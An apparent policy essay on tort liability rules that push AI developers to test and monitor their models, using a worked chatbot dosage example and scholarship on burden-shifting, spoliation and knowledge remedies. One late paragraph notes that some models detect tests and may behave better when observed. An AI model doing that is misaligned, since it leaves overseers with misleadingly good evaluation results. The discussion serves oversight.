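Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that companies are averse to risk, that insurers compete and charge fair premiums, that information is free and accurate, and that courts make no mistakes. They also count a company's dislike of uncertainty as a loss to society. Under these assumptions, a company facing strict liability stays ignorant only when that is also best for society. Counting dislike of uncertainty this way makes sense for a person who could lose her savings, but it is less convincing for a large corporation whose shareholders can spread their money across many companies.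 Someone drafting a rule for frontier AI needn't accept it.

Under negligence, the company values information more than society does, because an informed and careful company escapes liability. But learning can still leave an insured company worse off, even when failing to learn is itself a breach. This doesn't happen under the version of negligence that requires informed care only when the information was worth having.

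Better insurance can also solve the problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe a policy that charges everyone the same premium and refunds the extra cost of care to a company that discovers it is dangerous and takes the right precautions. For the chatbot developer, an equivalent policy would cost $3.6m, require the test and reimburse the $20m fix if the test found a danger. Including the cost of the test, the developer would pay $4.6m whatever the result.

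A simpler problem arises if the insurer charges every developer $10m whether or not it tests. A developer that tested and fixed its chatbot would then expect to spend $12.6m, and the insurer would get all the benefit. Annual renewals reduce this problem somewhat, because an insurer can raise the premium of a customer with a bad record. But renewals help only after people have been injured, and an insurer can learn little from past claims about a danger that has never caused one.

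### Insolvency

In the worked example, a start-up with less than $32.5m in assets would prefer not to look even under strict liability with perfect courts, because bankruptcy would spare it most of the $100m bill. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The large AI developers could pay $100m easily, but some of the disasters people fear from AI would bankrupt them too.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars. It can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in property damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability it has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it and the riskier release earns more.

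He thinks negligence works better here because the developer's precautions can affect whether it loses the case at all. Extra care against the larger disaster might persuade a jury that the developer acted reasonably, which could save the company. He argues that even a modest improvement in those odds is a significant incentive. This is one reason he prefers negligence to strict liability for catastrophic harm.

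In his second, more detailed example, a developer worth $5bn chooses among safety programs to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $200bn in damage. The first three columns below are his figures, and the last two follow from them by multiplication.

| Safety program | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
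| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer buys the basic program, although society would be far better off with the comprehensive one. Negligence leads to a better choice if the court is certain to clear any developer that bought the advanced program. The developer then pays $50m and owes no damages, which is less than the $60m alternative.

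Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to buy the comprehensive program. But on his own figures, the threat of damages isn't enough to justify the purchase, because a risk-neutral developer wouldn't spend $200m to avoid an expected cost of $60m, even if the program guaranteed victory in court. Fear for its reputation might make up the difference.

The figures also cast some doubt on his view that a useful incentive survives when the developer has to persuade the jury that it took care. Suppose a developer with the basic program would certainly lose. The advanced program is then worth buying only if it gives the developer a better than 60% chance of winning, and Ramakrishnan calls that chance small. A burden-shifting rule for catastrophic harm could therefore have nearly the same weakness as strict liability, unless it specifies fairly precisely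 which precautions will satisfy the court.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws a different conclusion from the risk of insolvency. It favors capped strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the developer as the only liable party. Like insolvency, a cap means that harm above a certain amount gives the developer no further reason to take care, but an insurer can cover a known maximum.

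Compulsory insurance could restore some of the missing incentive. A developer worth $5bn has little reason to buy $200bn of coverage by choice, since most of the benefit would go to victims it could not have paid. If the law required the coverage and an insurer charged a fair price, the premium would be $2bn with the basic program and $200m with the comprehensive one, so the comprehensive program would easily pay for itself. It is doubtful that any insurer could offer that much coverage, and one that did would need to see the developer's test results before setting a price.

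## Choosing what triggers the shift

A burden-shifting rule also needs a trigger, the fact a claimant must establish before the burden shifts. This could be the injury itself, the developer's failure to look for problems, a gap in its records, or its knowledge of the danger. The choice of trigger largely determines whether a developer is better off looking for problems or not.

In the worked example, a $1m test caught 80% of dangers, and injured people won only 10% of their cases. Suppose shifting the burden raises their chance of winning to 70%, another invented figure. The table shows the developer's expected cost under each trigger, assuming the developer fixes whatever the test finds. In the last column, the fix costs $80m instead of $20m.

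| Trigger | Not looking | Looking, $20m fix | Looking, $80m fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary law) | $1.0m | $2.8m | $7.6m |
| The harm itself | $7.0m | $4.0m | $8.8m |
| Failure to look | $7.0m | $2.8m | $7.6m |
| Records lost or withheld | $1.0m | $2.8m | $7.6m |
| Recorded knowledge of the danger | $1.0m | $2.8m | $7.6m |
| Cost to society, for comparison | $10.0m | $4.6m | $9.4m |

If the fix costs $20m, looking is cheaper for the developer than not looking only when the trigger is the harm or the failure to look. If the fix costs $80m, no trigger makes looking cheaper, although society would still gain $0.6m from it.

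### The harm itself

The oldest model for this trigger is *res ipsa loquitur*, which American courts state in two ways. In one version, the claimant shows that something under the defendant's exclusive control injured her. In the other, she shows that this type of accident ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position were careless. Ramakrishnan thinks control is a poor test for AI because it does little to separate careless developers from careful ones, so he builds his behavioral malfunction doctrine on the second version. The doctrine also has a precedent in product liability, where many states let a claimant reach the jury by showing an obvious malfunction, without identifying the defect that caused it.

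The weaker and stronger versions of the doctrine differ most when the jury can't decide. Under the permissive inference, the man with the damaged liver could reach the jury by proving only that the chatbot quadrupled the safe dose, but he would lose if the jury remained undecided. If the burden of persuasion were fully reversed, the developer would lose instead. The permissive inference is the version Ramakrishnan develops in detail.

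If the harm raises the claimant's chance of winning to 70% against every developer, looking costs $4.0m and not looking costs $7.0m. The $4.0m figure assumes that evidence of testing doesn't sway the jury. If that evidence brought the claimant's chance back down to 10%, looking would cost $2.8m. The jury has more freedom to give the evidence that much weight under a permissive inference than under a full reversal. But a permissive inference also leaves the jury free to excuse a developer that never tested, so that developer's costs may stay well below $7.0m.

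The malfunction doctrine covers only flagrant failures. Ramakrishnan's examples include a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. A companion chatbot that leaves a user slightly more isolated each month would probably not qualify. Developers would therefore have more reason to look for flagrant failures than for gradual ones, which are also harder for outsiders to notice.

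Ramakrishnan also considers the objection that claimants might investigate less. If a transcript is enough to reach the jury, a claimant's lawyer has less reason to investigate how the developer tested its model, what its safety staff advised and which risks it chose to accept. Such investigations can benefit people outside the lawsuit. He cites research on the car industry in which private litigators' investigations contributed directly to recalls. A harm trigger might lead developers to examine their models more closely but also reduce outside scrutiny of the developers.

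His reply is partly moral. He accepts that a legal system may sometimes have to deny compensation so that the public keeps access to a useful technology, but he finds it harder to justify making someone with a strong case pay for an investigation so that other people can benefit from the results. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and in practice so do awards for pain and suffering. The Raine family alleged that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing, and many later complaints against the company make similar allegations.

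These complaints are weak evidence for his prediction. The families filed them under rules that still required them to prove breach in a negligence claim, so they had reason to make such allegations anyway. If the doctrine also makes early settlements larger, more cases may end before anybody sees the developer's documents. The moral argument, which doesn't depend on how claimants would react, is stronger.

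Ramakrishnan's doctrine shifts only the burden of proof on breach. A harm trigger could also shift the burden on causation, and *The Data Gap* (Cecot, 2020) considers the effects of doing so in toxic substance cases. The claimant would show that she had significant exposure to an unstudied substance and later fell ill. The company would then have to pay unless it produced studies showing that the substance wasn't responsible.

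She expects some companies to finish long-term tests before selling their products, and others to start selling while they collect data, hoping to have enough by the time somebody sues. In both cases the companies would be looking for harm. But claimants could allege an almost endless variety of illnesses, and no set of studies could rule them all out. She thinks many unstudied substances would probably turn out to be fairly harmless, and many claimants would probably receive windfalls in the meantime. She concludes that such a rule might be worse than the present one.

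The same problem would arise if anyone who had used a chatbot and later become depressed could make its developer disprove the connection. Because depression and chatbot use are both common, the developer would pay for many injuries its model didn't cause, and looking harder for failures would do little to reduce what it paid. Leaving the claimant to prove causation, as Ramakrishnan does, avoids this.

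### Failure to test or monitor

Under Wagner's proposal for chemicals, a missing test triggers the shift. The worker with leukemia would have to prove that the manufacturer hadn't done minimal testing on the solvent, that her exposure to it was normal or foreseeable, and that she has a serious illness which the exposure might have caused. The standard for "might have caused" is low and excludes only links that are biologically implausible given what scientists know about the solvent, which may be little more than its chemical structure.

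The court would then presume causation. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with tests it ran after she sued, or by showing that the solvent belongs to a well-studied family of harmless chemicals. It could also blame another cause, such as smoking, but would have to prove it. Without such evidence, it would bear both kinds of scientific uncertainty, including questions no experiment could have answered.

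A manufacturer that tests more gets more protection:

| Testing done | Effect in court | Wagner's suggested interim standard |
|---|---|---|
| Less than minimal | The manufacturer must disprove causation | Anything short of the screening test |
| Minimal | The claimant must prove causation, as under ordinary law | One screening test on bacteria |
| State of the art, with results showing low risk | The manufacturer is immune, even if later research shows harm | The EPA's tests for new pesticides, or the tests for new drugs if people normally swallow the product |

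To claim immunity, a manufacturer would have to publish its test results and prove that the testing met the standard. Wagner would give industry five to ten years' notice before the rule took effect. She also suggests damages may need a cap, perhaps ten thousand times what the manufacturer gained by its neglect.

Minimal testing would be cheap. Screening 36,000 untested chemicals at about $3,000 each would cost a little over $100m, less than half the average cost she reports for testing one new drug. State-of-the-art testing could cost up to 100,000 times as much as the minimal test, so she expects it to attract mainly companies that face very high risks or already have to do the tests for a regulator.

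The rule could be harsh on a company that skipped a $3,000 test and then had to pay for a case of leukemia it didn't cause. Wagner answers that a heavy penalty makes sense when compliance is cheap and violators have a good chance of going unnoticed. She also expects the harshness to be temporary, because companies will soon learn what the rule requires and run the test.

In the chatbot example, not looking costs $7.0m under a failure-to-look trigger, while looking still costs $2.8m. Looking therefore saves $4.2m, compared with $3.0m under the harm trigger, because a developer that tests goes back to facing claimants who rarely win. The rule encourages looking as long as claimants win more than 28% of their cases against developers that didn't look, so even a fairly weak presumption could be enough.

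This trigger is worse, however, for people hurt by a danger that the test missed, who would win 10% of the time, compared with 70% under the harm trigger. A drafter who cares mainly about compensation might reasonably prefer the harm trigger and accept a somewhat weaker incentive to look.

Rewarding a company for testing also doesn't ensure that it acts on the results. Wagner concedes that under her middle tier, a company that gets a bad result can stop there and still face a claimant who can't prove causation. The trigger gives the chatbot developer a reason to look for the danger, but the developer fixes it only because the penalty for knowing would expose it to an expected $135m if it launched with the finding in its files.

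With an $80m fix, the same penalty discourages looking. A developer that looks has an 8% chance of finding a danger it will have to fix, which brings the cost of looking to $7.6m. Not looking costs $7.0m, so the developer skips a test that would have lowered society's costs from $10.0m to $9.4m. This happens whenever the fix costs between $72.5m and $87.5m. Above that range, the test isn't worth running for society either. A stronger presumption would help, since looking costs the developer less than not looking if claimants win more than 76% of their cases against a developer that didn't look. Dropping the penalty for knowing would persuade the developer to run the test, but it would then launch without the fix.

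#### Which element to presume

A drafter using this trigger also has to shift the burden of proof on causation. If the man with the damaged liver shows that the developer ran no dosage test and that careful developers run one, he has more or less proved breach already, so a presumption of breach would help him little. He can't easily show that a test would have exposed the error and that the developer would have corrected it.

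Courts already relax this kind of proof. A person injured because a product carried no warning can rarely prove that she would have read and followed one. Some courts therefore apply a heeding presumption, which lets a claimant reach the jury with fairly weak evidence on the point. Ramakrishnan mentions it among several ways judges have eased proof of causation. Under a similar rule for AI, courts would presume that a developer would have heeded the result of a test it failed to run.

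*Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals decision, went further. A woman took an excessive dose of a prescription drug and developed a serious illness. Even the permitted dose carried some risk, so it was hard to prove that the excess caused her illness. The court held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. The careless party then has to produce evidence of another explanation.

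Cecot stresses that the woman had already shown that the drug could cause her illness. The court distinguished her case from toxic exposures that take years to produce symptoms. The man's transcript puts him in a similar position, because it shows that the model can give the dangerous answer and did give it to him. A user who became depressed over a year has no such evidence, so a presumption based on *Zuchowicz* might not help her.

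#### Pennsylvania's drilling rule

Pennsylvania applies a related rule to oil and gas wells. According to the state's Department of Environmental Protection, the law presumes that an operator polluted a water supply within 1,000 feet of its well if the pollution appeared within six months after it drilled or altered the well. For "unconventional" wells, mostly fracked shale wells, the limits are 2,500 feet and 12 months.

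Cecot describes the operator as presumptively liable if it fails to test the water beforehand, but the statute's presumption covers every operator within those limits, whether or not it tested. The defenses listed by Pennsylvania DEP include a survey showing that the pollution was there before the drilling, and the landowner's refusal to allow a survey. An operator that wants to rely on a survey must hire an independent certified laboratory and give the results to the regulator and the landowner, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. The harm therefore triggers the presumption, and evidence from earlier testing is one way to rebut it.

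This combination would suit AI in some respects, because the burden would shift without the claimant having to find out what the developer had tested, and the developer would have to produce its own records. But a driller has an easier decision than an AI developer. A survey that finds dirty water gives the driller a defense, because it hadn't drilled yet, while a dosage test that finds dangerous answers creates evidence against the developer. The drilling rule therefore shows how to write the incentive into a statute, but it doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is getting developers to run tests whose results could be used against them.

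Under Cecot's own compromise, a company would escape the shifted burden if it had set up a system to monitor possible harms over time and shared the results. The court would have to decide whether the system was thorough enough to detect the kind of harm the claimant alleges. For a chatbot, the court might ask whether the developer's monitoring could have detected worsening depression across months of conversations, or only single messages that mentioned suicide. A developer that releases a model with unfamiliar risks may find a monitoring requirement easier to satisfy than a testing requirement, because it can watch for failures it didn't know how to test for in advance.

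### Missing or withheld records

If a party destroys evidence or fails to preserve it, which lawyers call spoliation, judges have long been able to let the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. This assumption is called an adverse inference. Suppose the developer did run a dosage test and deleted the results after receiving a letter from the man's lawyer. The jury could then assume that the chatbot had failed the test.

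In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this remedy for electronic records. A judge can tell jurors to presume that lost material was unfavorable only after finding that the party who lost it intended to deprive its opponent of it. The rule covers only material that the party should have preserved for a lawsuit that was underway or foreseeable. A company that deletes its test results every 90 days, long before any injury, may therefore avoid this presumption.

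A legislature could write a stricter rule that shifts the burden whenever a developer loses or withholds a relevant record, whatever its reasons. The European Union's revised product liability rules presume a defect when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. Such a rule works well against a developer that tests and hides the result, but it has no effect on one that never tests, because it has no record to lose or withhold. In the example, the developer that never tests still expects to pay $1.0m, which makes not testing the cheapest way to comply. A developer that tests expects to pay $2.8m if it keeps its records and $4.0m if it carelessly loses them.

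The rule can avoid this result only by also covering records that the developer should have created. Wagner mentions another scholar's suggestion that juries draw an adverse inference from the mere failure to test. Extending the rule this way turns the records trigger into a failure-to-look trigger, under which a developer that stays ignorant faces the same $7.0m cost.

Some courts have reasoned this way about evidence that never existed. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a chemical plant kept no record of its toxic spills and never installed the chimney monitors it had promised a state agency. The court wrote that the plant was demanding proof that its own conduct had made impossible. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a 1970 California case, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody knew how it had happened. A lifeguard might have saved them or at least seen what went wrong.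 The court shifted the burden of persuasion on causation to the hotel, partly, as Ramakrishnan notes, because of how culpable the hotel was.

Both defendants had broken existing rules. Environmental regulations required the plant to monitor and report its releases, and a county inspector had notified the hotel of its safety violations three times, so a judge could say exactly what was missing. If no statute or regulation requires a developer to log conversations or save test results, a court would have to decide after the injury which records a reasonable developer would have kept. A legislature that chooses this trigger should probably list the required records in advance.

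*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* proposes a version that applies even when a developer never made the relevant records. A developer whose model derives mainly from an unlawful one would have to document an independent and lawful origin, or rebuild the model to fix the problem. A developer with no documentation would lose. This is less demanding than it may seem, because developers choose their training data and could record where it came from. They would have to investigate before they could record how often a model gives dangerous medical advice.

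Usage logs raise another problem, because a developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't receive any. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law already partly discourages developers from avoiding evidence this way, because a developer that chooses the riskier form of release without a good reason is more likely to lose on breach. A rule that treated every absent log as a missing record would discourage publishing weights much more strongly, and would also penalize developers that had good reasons to publish them. A drafter could instead require test records from every developer and usage logs only from those that host their models.

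### Recorded knowledge of the danger

A rule that shifts the burden only when the developer's own files show that it knew of the danger spares companies that did not know and targets those that knowingly put the public at risk. It is also simple for courts to apply, since a single test report may settle whether the burden shifts.

American chemical regulation has a trigger of this kind, though it creates a duty to report instead of shifting the burden of proof. Cecot explains that the EPA generally doesn't require companies to supply toxicity data for the substances they use in industrial processes. A company must report when it has reason to believe that a substance is harmful, and it is less likely to have such a reason if it has never studied the substance.

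In the example, the main figures are the same under a knowledge trigger as under ordinary law, at $1.0m for a developer that doesn't look and $2.8m for one that looks and fixes what it finds.

The trigger does change the position of a developer that looks and can't afford to fix what it finds. If the fix costs $80m, a developer under ordinary law whose findings carried no extra risk would launch anyway and expect to pay $2.0m in total. If the finding raises the claimants' chance of winning to 70%, the expected total rises to $6.8m. The developer still launches, because the fix costs more than the $70m it expects to pay in damages. The trigger has made looking more than three times as expensive without making anyone safer. A developer that suspects its model has such a problem therefore has a strong reason not to confirm it.

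Partial knowledge of a risk can also hurt a company in court. DuPont had used a chemical called C-8 in making Teflon since the 1950s without testing the long-term effects of exposure. When residents of West Virginia sued over contaminated drinking water in 2001, they had no epidemiological studies linking C-8 to any of the more than thirty conditions they blamed on it. Cecot writes that most courts today would throw out such a case. The West Virginia court let it proceed as a class action, after finding signs of C-8 in the water and evidence that people inside DuPont had increasingly questioned whether the chemical was safe. DuPont then agreed to fund a $20m study, which linked C-8 to six of the conditions.

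The public benefited from that study. But the residents would have had a weaker case if nobody at DuPont had written anything down, so another company could learn that raising doubts internally is dangerous unless it intends to resolve them.

A knowledge trigger is more useful when the information reaches the developer without the developer having to look for it. Suppose a hospital writes to the developer about three patients who followed the chatbot's dosage advice. Under ordinary law, a fix would cost $20m and expected damages are $10m, so the developer does nothing. If the letter shifts the burden, expected damages rise to $70m and the developer corrects the model. The developer might respond by making itself hard to contact, so the rule would need to specify an address where anyone can send a report, and count a report as knowledge whether or not an employee reads it.

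## Setting and enforcing the standard of testing and monitoring

A rule that rewards developers for looking for failures works only if somebody can tell whether they looked. In the 1960s, Harvey Aluminum was fighting a court order to control smoke that was ruining cherry orchards near its Oregon plant. *The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) describes how the company gave the appeals court new test results suggesting that it had already solved part of the problem, although it had run those tests during a month when the plant was shut down.

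### Token testing

A developer can get much the same benefit without lying. Suppose a statute shifts the burden of proof unless the developer tested its chatbot for dangerous medical advice, but doesn't define what counts as a test. The developer asks fifty simple questions about common medicines, which almost any recent model would answer correctly, and files the results. This token test costs $0.1m and detects 5% of dangers, while the proper test in the worked example costs $1m and detects 80%. As before, the developer spends $20m to fix any danger it finds. Claimants win 10% of their cases if the testing satisfies the duty and 70% if it doesn't.

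| Testing done | Developer's cost if it satisfies the duty | Developer's cost if it doesn't | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | $7.0m | $10.0m |
| Token test | $1.15m | $6.85m | $9.7m |
| Proper test | $2.8m | $4.0m | $4.6m |

If courts accept the token test, the developer saves $5.85m compared with not testing, but society saves only $0.3m. The man with the damaged liver again has only a 10% chance of winning, because of a test that was unlikely to find the error. If courts reject the token test, running it saves the developer almost nothing, and the proper test becomes the cheapest choice.

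A cheap test can still be useful. If a $0.1m test detected half of all dangers, it would lower society's cost to $6.1m, providing most of the benefit of the proper test for a tenth of the price. The bacterial screening test that Wagner proposed as an interim minimum for chemicals was roughly like this. It might miss more than half of the substances that cause cancer in rodents, but more than 80% of its positive results were correct. To tell a useful cheap test from a token one, a court needs evidence of how many dangers the test could have found, and the developer may be the only party that has it.

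### Stopping after a bad result

A test often gives a developer reason to worry without showing what is wrong. Suppose a quick screen leads the developer to think there is an even chance that its chatbot is dangerous, and a further $1m investigation would settle the question. If the screen alone satisfies the duty and claimants still win 10% of the time, stopping there costs the developer an expected $5m. Investigating costs an expected $11m, because the developer pays $1m for the investigation and has an even chance of needing a $20m fix. The expected cost to society is $50m if the developer stops and $11m if it investigates.

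The worrying result could itself help claimants, and once their chance of winning passed 22%, the developer would prefer to investigate. Wagner didn't expect this with chemicals, because claimants would still be unable to prove causation. She thought only market pressure would lead a manufacturer to do more tests. Her minimum standard doesn't require follow-up, which she concedes most people will see as a deficiency.

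In theory, she would prefer manufacturers to keep testing until the results showed no significant risk. If the results stayed inconclusive, manufacturers would have to monitor exposed people continuously. She rejected this version because scientists would struggle to agree on the sequence of tests, and deciding when to stop testing would require judgment. She thought the requirements had to be unambiguous because the penalties were so large.

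An AI rule could include a narrower follow-up duty. For example, if the rate of dangerous answers in a test exceeded a stated figure, the developer would have to repeat the test on a larger scale, look for the cause and record what it decided to do. But a fixed figure would give developers a reason to choose questions that keep the rate below it, so the duty would work better if somebody else chose the questions.

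### Fixed minimums and reasonable care

Wagner wants a national checklist of required tests, preferably approved by Congress. Until one exists, courts could assemble a rough version from agency regulations and scientific reports. With a checklist, a company knows what it must do before it sells anything, and a claimant can show that a required test wasn't done without a long dispute over what was reasonable. Wagner accepts that a checklist would require too much testing of some products and too little of others.

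A checklist can include only harms that somebody knows how to test for. Her interim minimum covered cancer but not damage to reproduction or the nervous system, because scientists had no comparably quick and cheap tests for them. A checklist for chatbots would probably cover dosage errors well before it covered how a year of conversations affects a lonely user. A developer could then satisfy every item while knowing almost nothing about that effect.

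The alternative is to require whatever testing a reasonable developer would do. A court could then reject the fifty easy questions even though no statute had prohibited them, but developers would be less sure what they had to do. This uncertainty matters less than one might expect in the worked example, where courts do less damage by sometimes rejecting the proper test than by usually accepting the token one. If the proper test were certain to satisfy the court, a developer would choose the token test only if it had a better than 71% chance of being accepted. Even if courts gave the proper test no credit, the token test would be cheaper only if they accepted it more than half the time.

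A drafter could combine the two standards. Missing an item on the checklist would shift the burden automatically, so the simplest cases would remain easy to decide. A developer that had completed the checklist would normally avoid the shift, but a claimant could still trigger it by showing that the developer's testing had little chance of finding the kind of danger that injured her. This sacrifices some of the certainty Wagner wanted, and the claimant would need an expert. But it would stop the checklist from becoming a list of the cheapest acceptable tests.

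### Keeping the standard up to date

A chemical stays the same after its manufacturer tests it, but a chatbot's developer may have updated the model several times between the dosage test and the man's question, or connected it to new software. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes a review whenever somebody wants to use a tested model for a new purpose. One of its examples is a tool built to help with bail decisions that its seller later marketed for sentencing. Such a review is practical for a specialized tool, but users of a general-purpose chatbot find new purposes for it every day. It would be more realistic to require new tests when the developer makes a substantial update, gives the model new abilities or starts marketing it for a new use.

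Continuing duties to monitor use and investigate incidents would cover some of the remaining gaps. The developer would have to respond to the hospital that reported three overdoses, even if the chatbot had passed every test before release. But a company could also make only a token effort at monitoring, by assigning one employee to read a million complaints or scanning conversations only for words that rarely appear in dangerous ones. A monitoring standard therefore needs to specify which signs of harm monitoring should be able to detect and how quickly somebody must follow up. For a company that publishes its model's weights, the duties would have to rely more on testing before release and on reports from outsiders.

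Published tests also become less useful. Rane points out that developers train large models on nearly everything searchable online, including many of the tests researchers use to evaluate them. If a statute listed its dosage questions, later models might learn the answers without becoming safer on questions worded differently. Organizers of machine-learning competitions avoid this problem by withholding the final test data from contestants. An AI law could specify what the tests must measure and leave the questions to an outside body that keeps them secret and replaces them regularly.

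Secrecy makes the results harder to check, and Rane also wants the data and code behind safety tests to be open to verification. If publishing them would reveal trade secrets, Rane would accept secure access for trusted third parties instead. The same arrangement could protect unused test questions.

Some models can also already detect when they are being tested. This doesn't necessarily change their behavior, but if a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a developer could test diligently and still get misleadingly good results. The problem is probably more serious for tests of deception or rule-breaking than for a dosage test, which mainly checks whether the model can produce the right answer. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use would help, which is another reason a single test before release should not satisfy the whole duty.

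### Independent testers

Rane proposes that courts presume that AI is less predictable than people, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant chance of harming people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence that independent third parties had tested the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. Courts would ask who supplied the test data, whether an outsider had verified that the sample was representative, and whether anybody had removed embarrassing examples. The fifty easy questions would fail most of these checks.

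It is hard to say what a representative sample would contain for a general-purpose chatbot. A sample that matched ordinary use might include very few questions about overdoses, so a drafter should probably require extra testing of rare but dangerous requests.

Rane also claims, incorrectly, that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI cites its public safety scorecard. The developer can choose both the tests in such a document and what to publish about them, which is a more serious weakness.

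Outsiders may not be much freer to criticize. Ramakrishnan thinks independent evaluators have strong reasons to avoid jeopardizing their access to the models, since developers can withdraw it. A rule that rewards outside testing could add to this pressure. In the worked example, a favorable report would be worth several million dollars to the developer, and a tester known for strictness might lose customers to a more lenient one.

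For complicated studies, Wagner suggests that the government certify "objective testing centers" or approve the method of an individual study, possibly before it begins. Courts would presume that certified testing was sound unless a claimant proved otherwise. Approval in advance is especially useful because the developer must commit to a method before it knows which one will give the most flattering result. Wagner admits that agencies might never have the resources for certification. The government would also need to give AI testers a legal right of access, and ideally assign them to developers instead of letting developers choose.

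Even certified testing may be dishonest or biased. A court can easily count the tests on a checklist, but it is much harder to show that a scientist's judgment favored her employer. Wagner proposes criminal penalties for fraud and detailed protocols to limit bias. She also argues that requiring tests would almost certainly improve matters even if many manufacturers cheated without being caught. On the figures for the token test, she is right by a small margin, since society's cost falls from $10.0m to $9.7m.

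### Extra damages for failing to look

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make developers pay more for not knowing about failures. One would make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the incident, or hadn't taken reasonable measures to do so. Another would impose extra damages on a developer that hadn't hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to check periodically for the kind of risk involved in the incident. The extra damages could go to the claimant or the government.

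These penalties apply only after a claimant wins, which is a serious weakness when claimants rarely win. Suppose a developer can avoid the extra damages by hiring an independent tester to run the proper $1m test. If the chatbot has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the injured people would then have a 10% chance of winning, a developer that doesn't look pays damages only 1% of the time. The extra damages would have to exceed $180m, on top of $100m in compensation, to make looking cheaper.

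Encouraging disclosure could require even larger extra damages. Suppose the chatbot has already caused $100m of harm, but nobody outside the company has noticed the connection. The victims have a 10% chance of winning if the company stays silent and a 90% chance if it discloses the incident. Without extra damages, the expected cost is $10m for silence and $90m for disclosure. The extra damages would have to exceed $800m before disclosure became cheaper, and many companies couldn't pay that much.

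Very large penalties may also encourage recklessness. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer expecting a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" by taking more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He finds this especially alarming when developers are already racing to build more capable systems.

He therefore also considers making officers and directors personally liable if a developer without independent investigators wrongfully causes certain catastrophic harms. They couldn't compensate the victims of a $200bn disaster, but the threat of losing their own savings might deter them from skipping an evaluation. That threat would be much weaker if the company's insurance paid on their behalf, as it usually does for outside directors, so a drafter would need to decide whether to restrict that coverage.

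Another of his proposals would help keep standards current. After a catastrophe, a developer and its leaders could face penalties for omitting a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer had used, if that precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Once one company adopted a better test, its competitors would have a reason to adopt it too, without waiting for a regulator to revise a checklist. But victims would have to find out what other developers were doing, and developers might respond by revealing less about their methods. The proposal also wouldn't penalize developers for omitting a test that no company has tried.

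Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas deserve consideration, but doubts that any change to liability rules can fully counteract the incentive to avoid evidence.

### Ordering the company to fund the missing study

Lahav defines a "knowledge remedy" as a court order requiring a wrongdoer to pay for new information about the harm it may have caused. She would require the claimant to present evidence of wrongdoing, such as creating a dangerous condition. The claimant must also be unable to prove the case because the company has better information and nobody in the lawsuit has enough incentive to produce the missing research.

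Lahav's main example is the settlement over DuPont's C-8 pollution. She reports that DuPont committed $107m to a community health study. Cecot gives $20m, probably because the two figures cover different parts of the work. The project collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 residents. DuPont and the community jointly chose independent scientists, and DuPont agreed not to dispute general causation for any disease the scientists found was probably linked to C-8. The residents would give up their claims for diseases without a probable link. About 3,500 people later sued over their injuries.

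DuPont agreed to all this in a settlement. Earlier in the case, a trial judge had ordered it to pay for blood tests, but an appeals court overturned the order because each side normally pays for its own evidence. Lahav thinks the appeals court confused a knowledge remedy with discovery, the ordinary exchange of evidence before trial. Discovery makes a company hand over information it already has, while a knowledge remedy makes it pay to produce information that doesn't yet exist.

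This remedy would suit the user who became depressed after a year with a companion chatbot and can't afford the large study she needs. But the developer may replace the model several times before researchers finish, so the court would need to order it to preserve the version she used as well as the logs. She would also have to wait, perhaps for years, for a result that might not help her. Lahav accepts that delay is a significant drawback, especially for people who would have won without the study.

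Lahav raises another objection that matters more for incentives. If courts order the research only after somebody complains, a company may decide to wait and pay for it then. In the worked example, suppose a study would raise the claimants' chance of winning from 10% to 90%, and a developer that had tested properly would never face an order. Looking would then be cheaper than waiting if courts ordered studies in more than about 23% of cases. She describes the remedy as exceptional, so developers probably wouldn't expect it that often.

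She writes that Wagner's rule, which penalizes a failure to test before anybody is hurt, would be better in an ideal world. Lahav offers the knowledge remedy as a second-best solution because she found no court that recognized a common-law duty to test. (The Restatement passage that Lin quotes makes sellers responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed, which isn't quite the same as a duty that somebody can enforce before an injury.)

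In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2023) builds on Lahav's idea, arguing that tort law should make corporations disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. But she also describes companies that manipulate research to delay or reduce their liability. A developer ordered to investigate itself might similarly spend heavily on a test no harder than the fifty easy questions. The independent scientists in the DuPont case were therefore at least as important as the money.

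### Requiring the tests directly

A regulator can require a test before anybody is injured and fine a developer that doesn't run it. In the worked example, a fine of just over $1.8m would make the proper test cheaper than not looking, if the regulator fined every violator. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to be twice as large. Extra damages had to exceed $180m because a developer that didn't look would pay them only 1% of the time.

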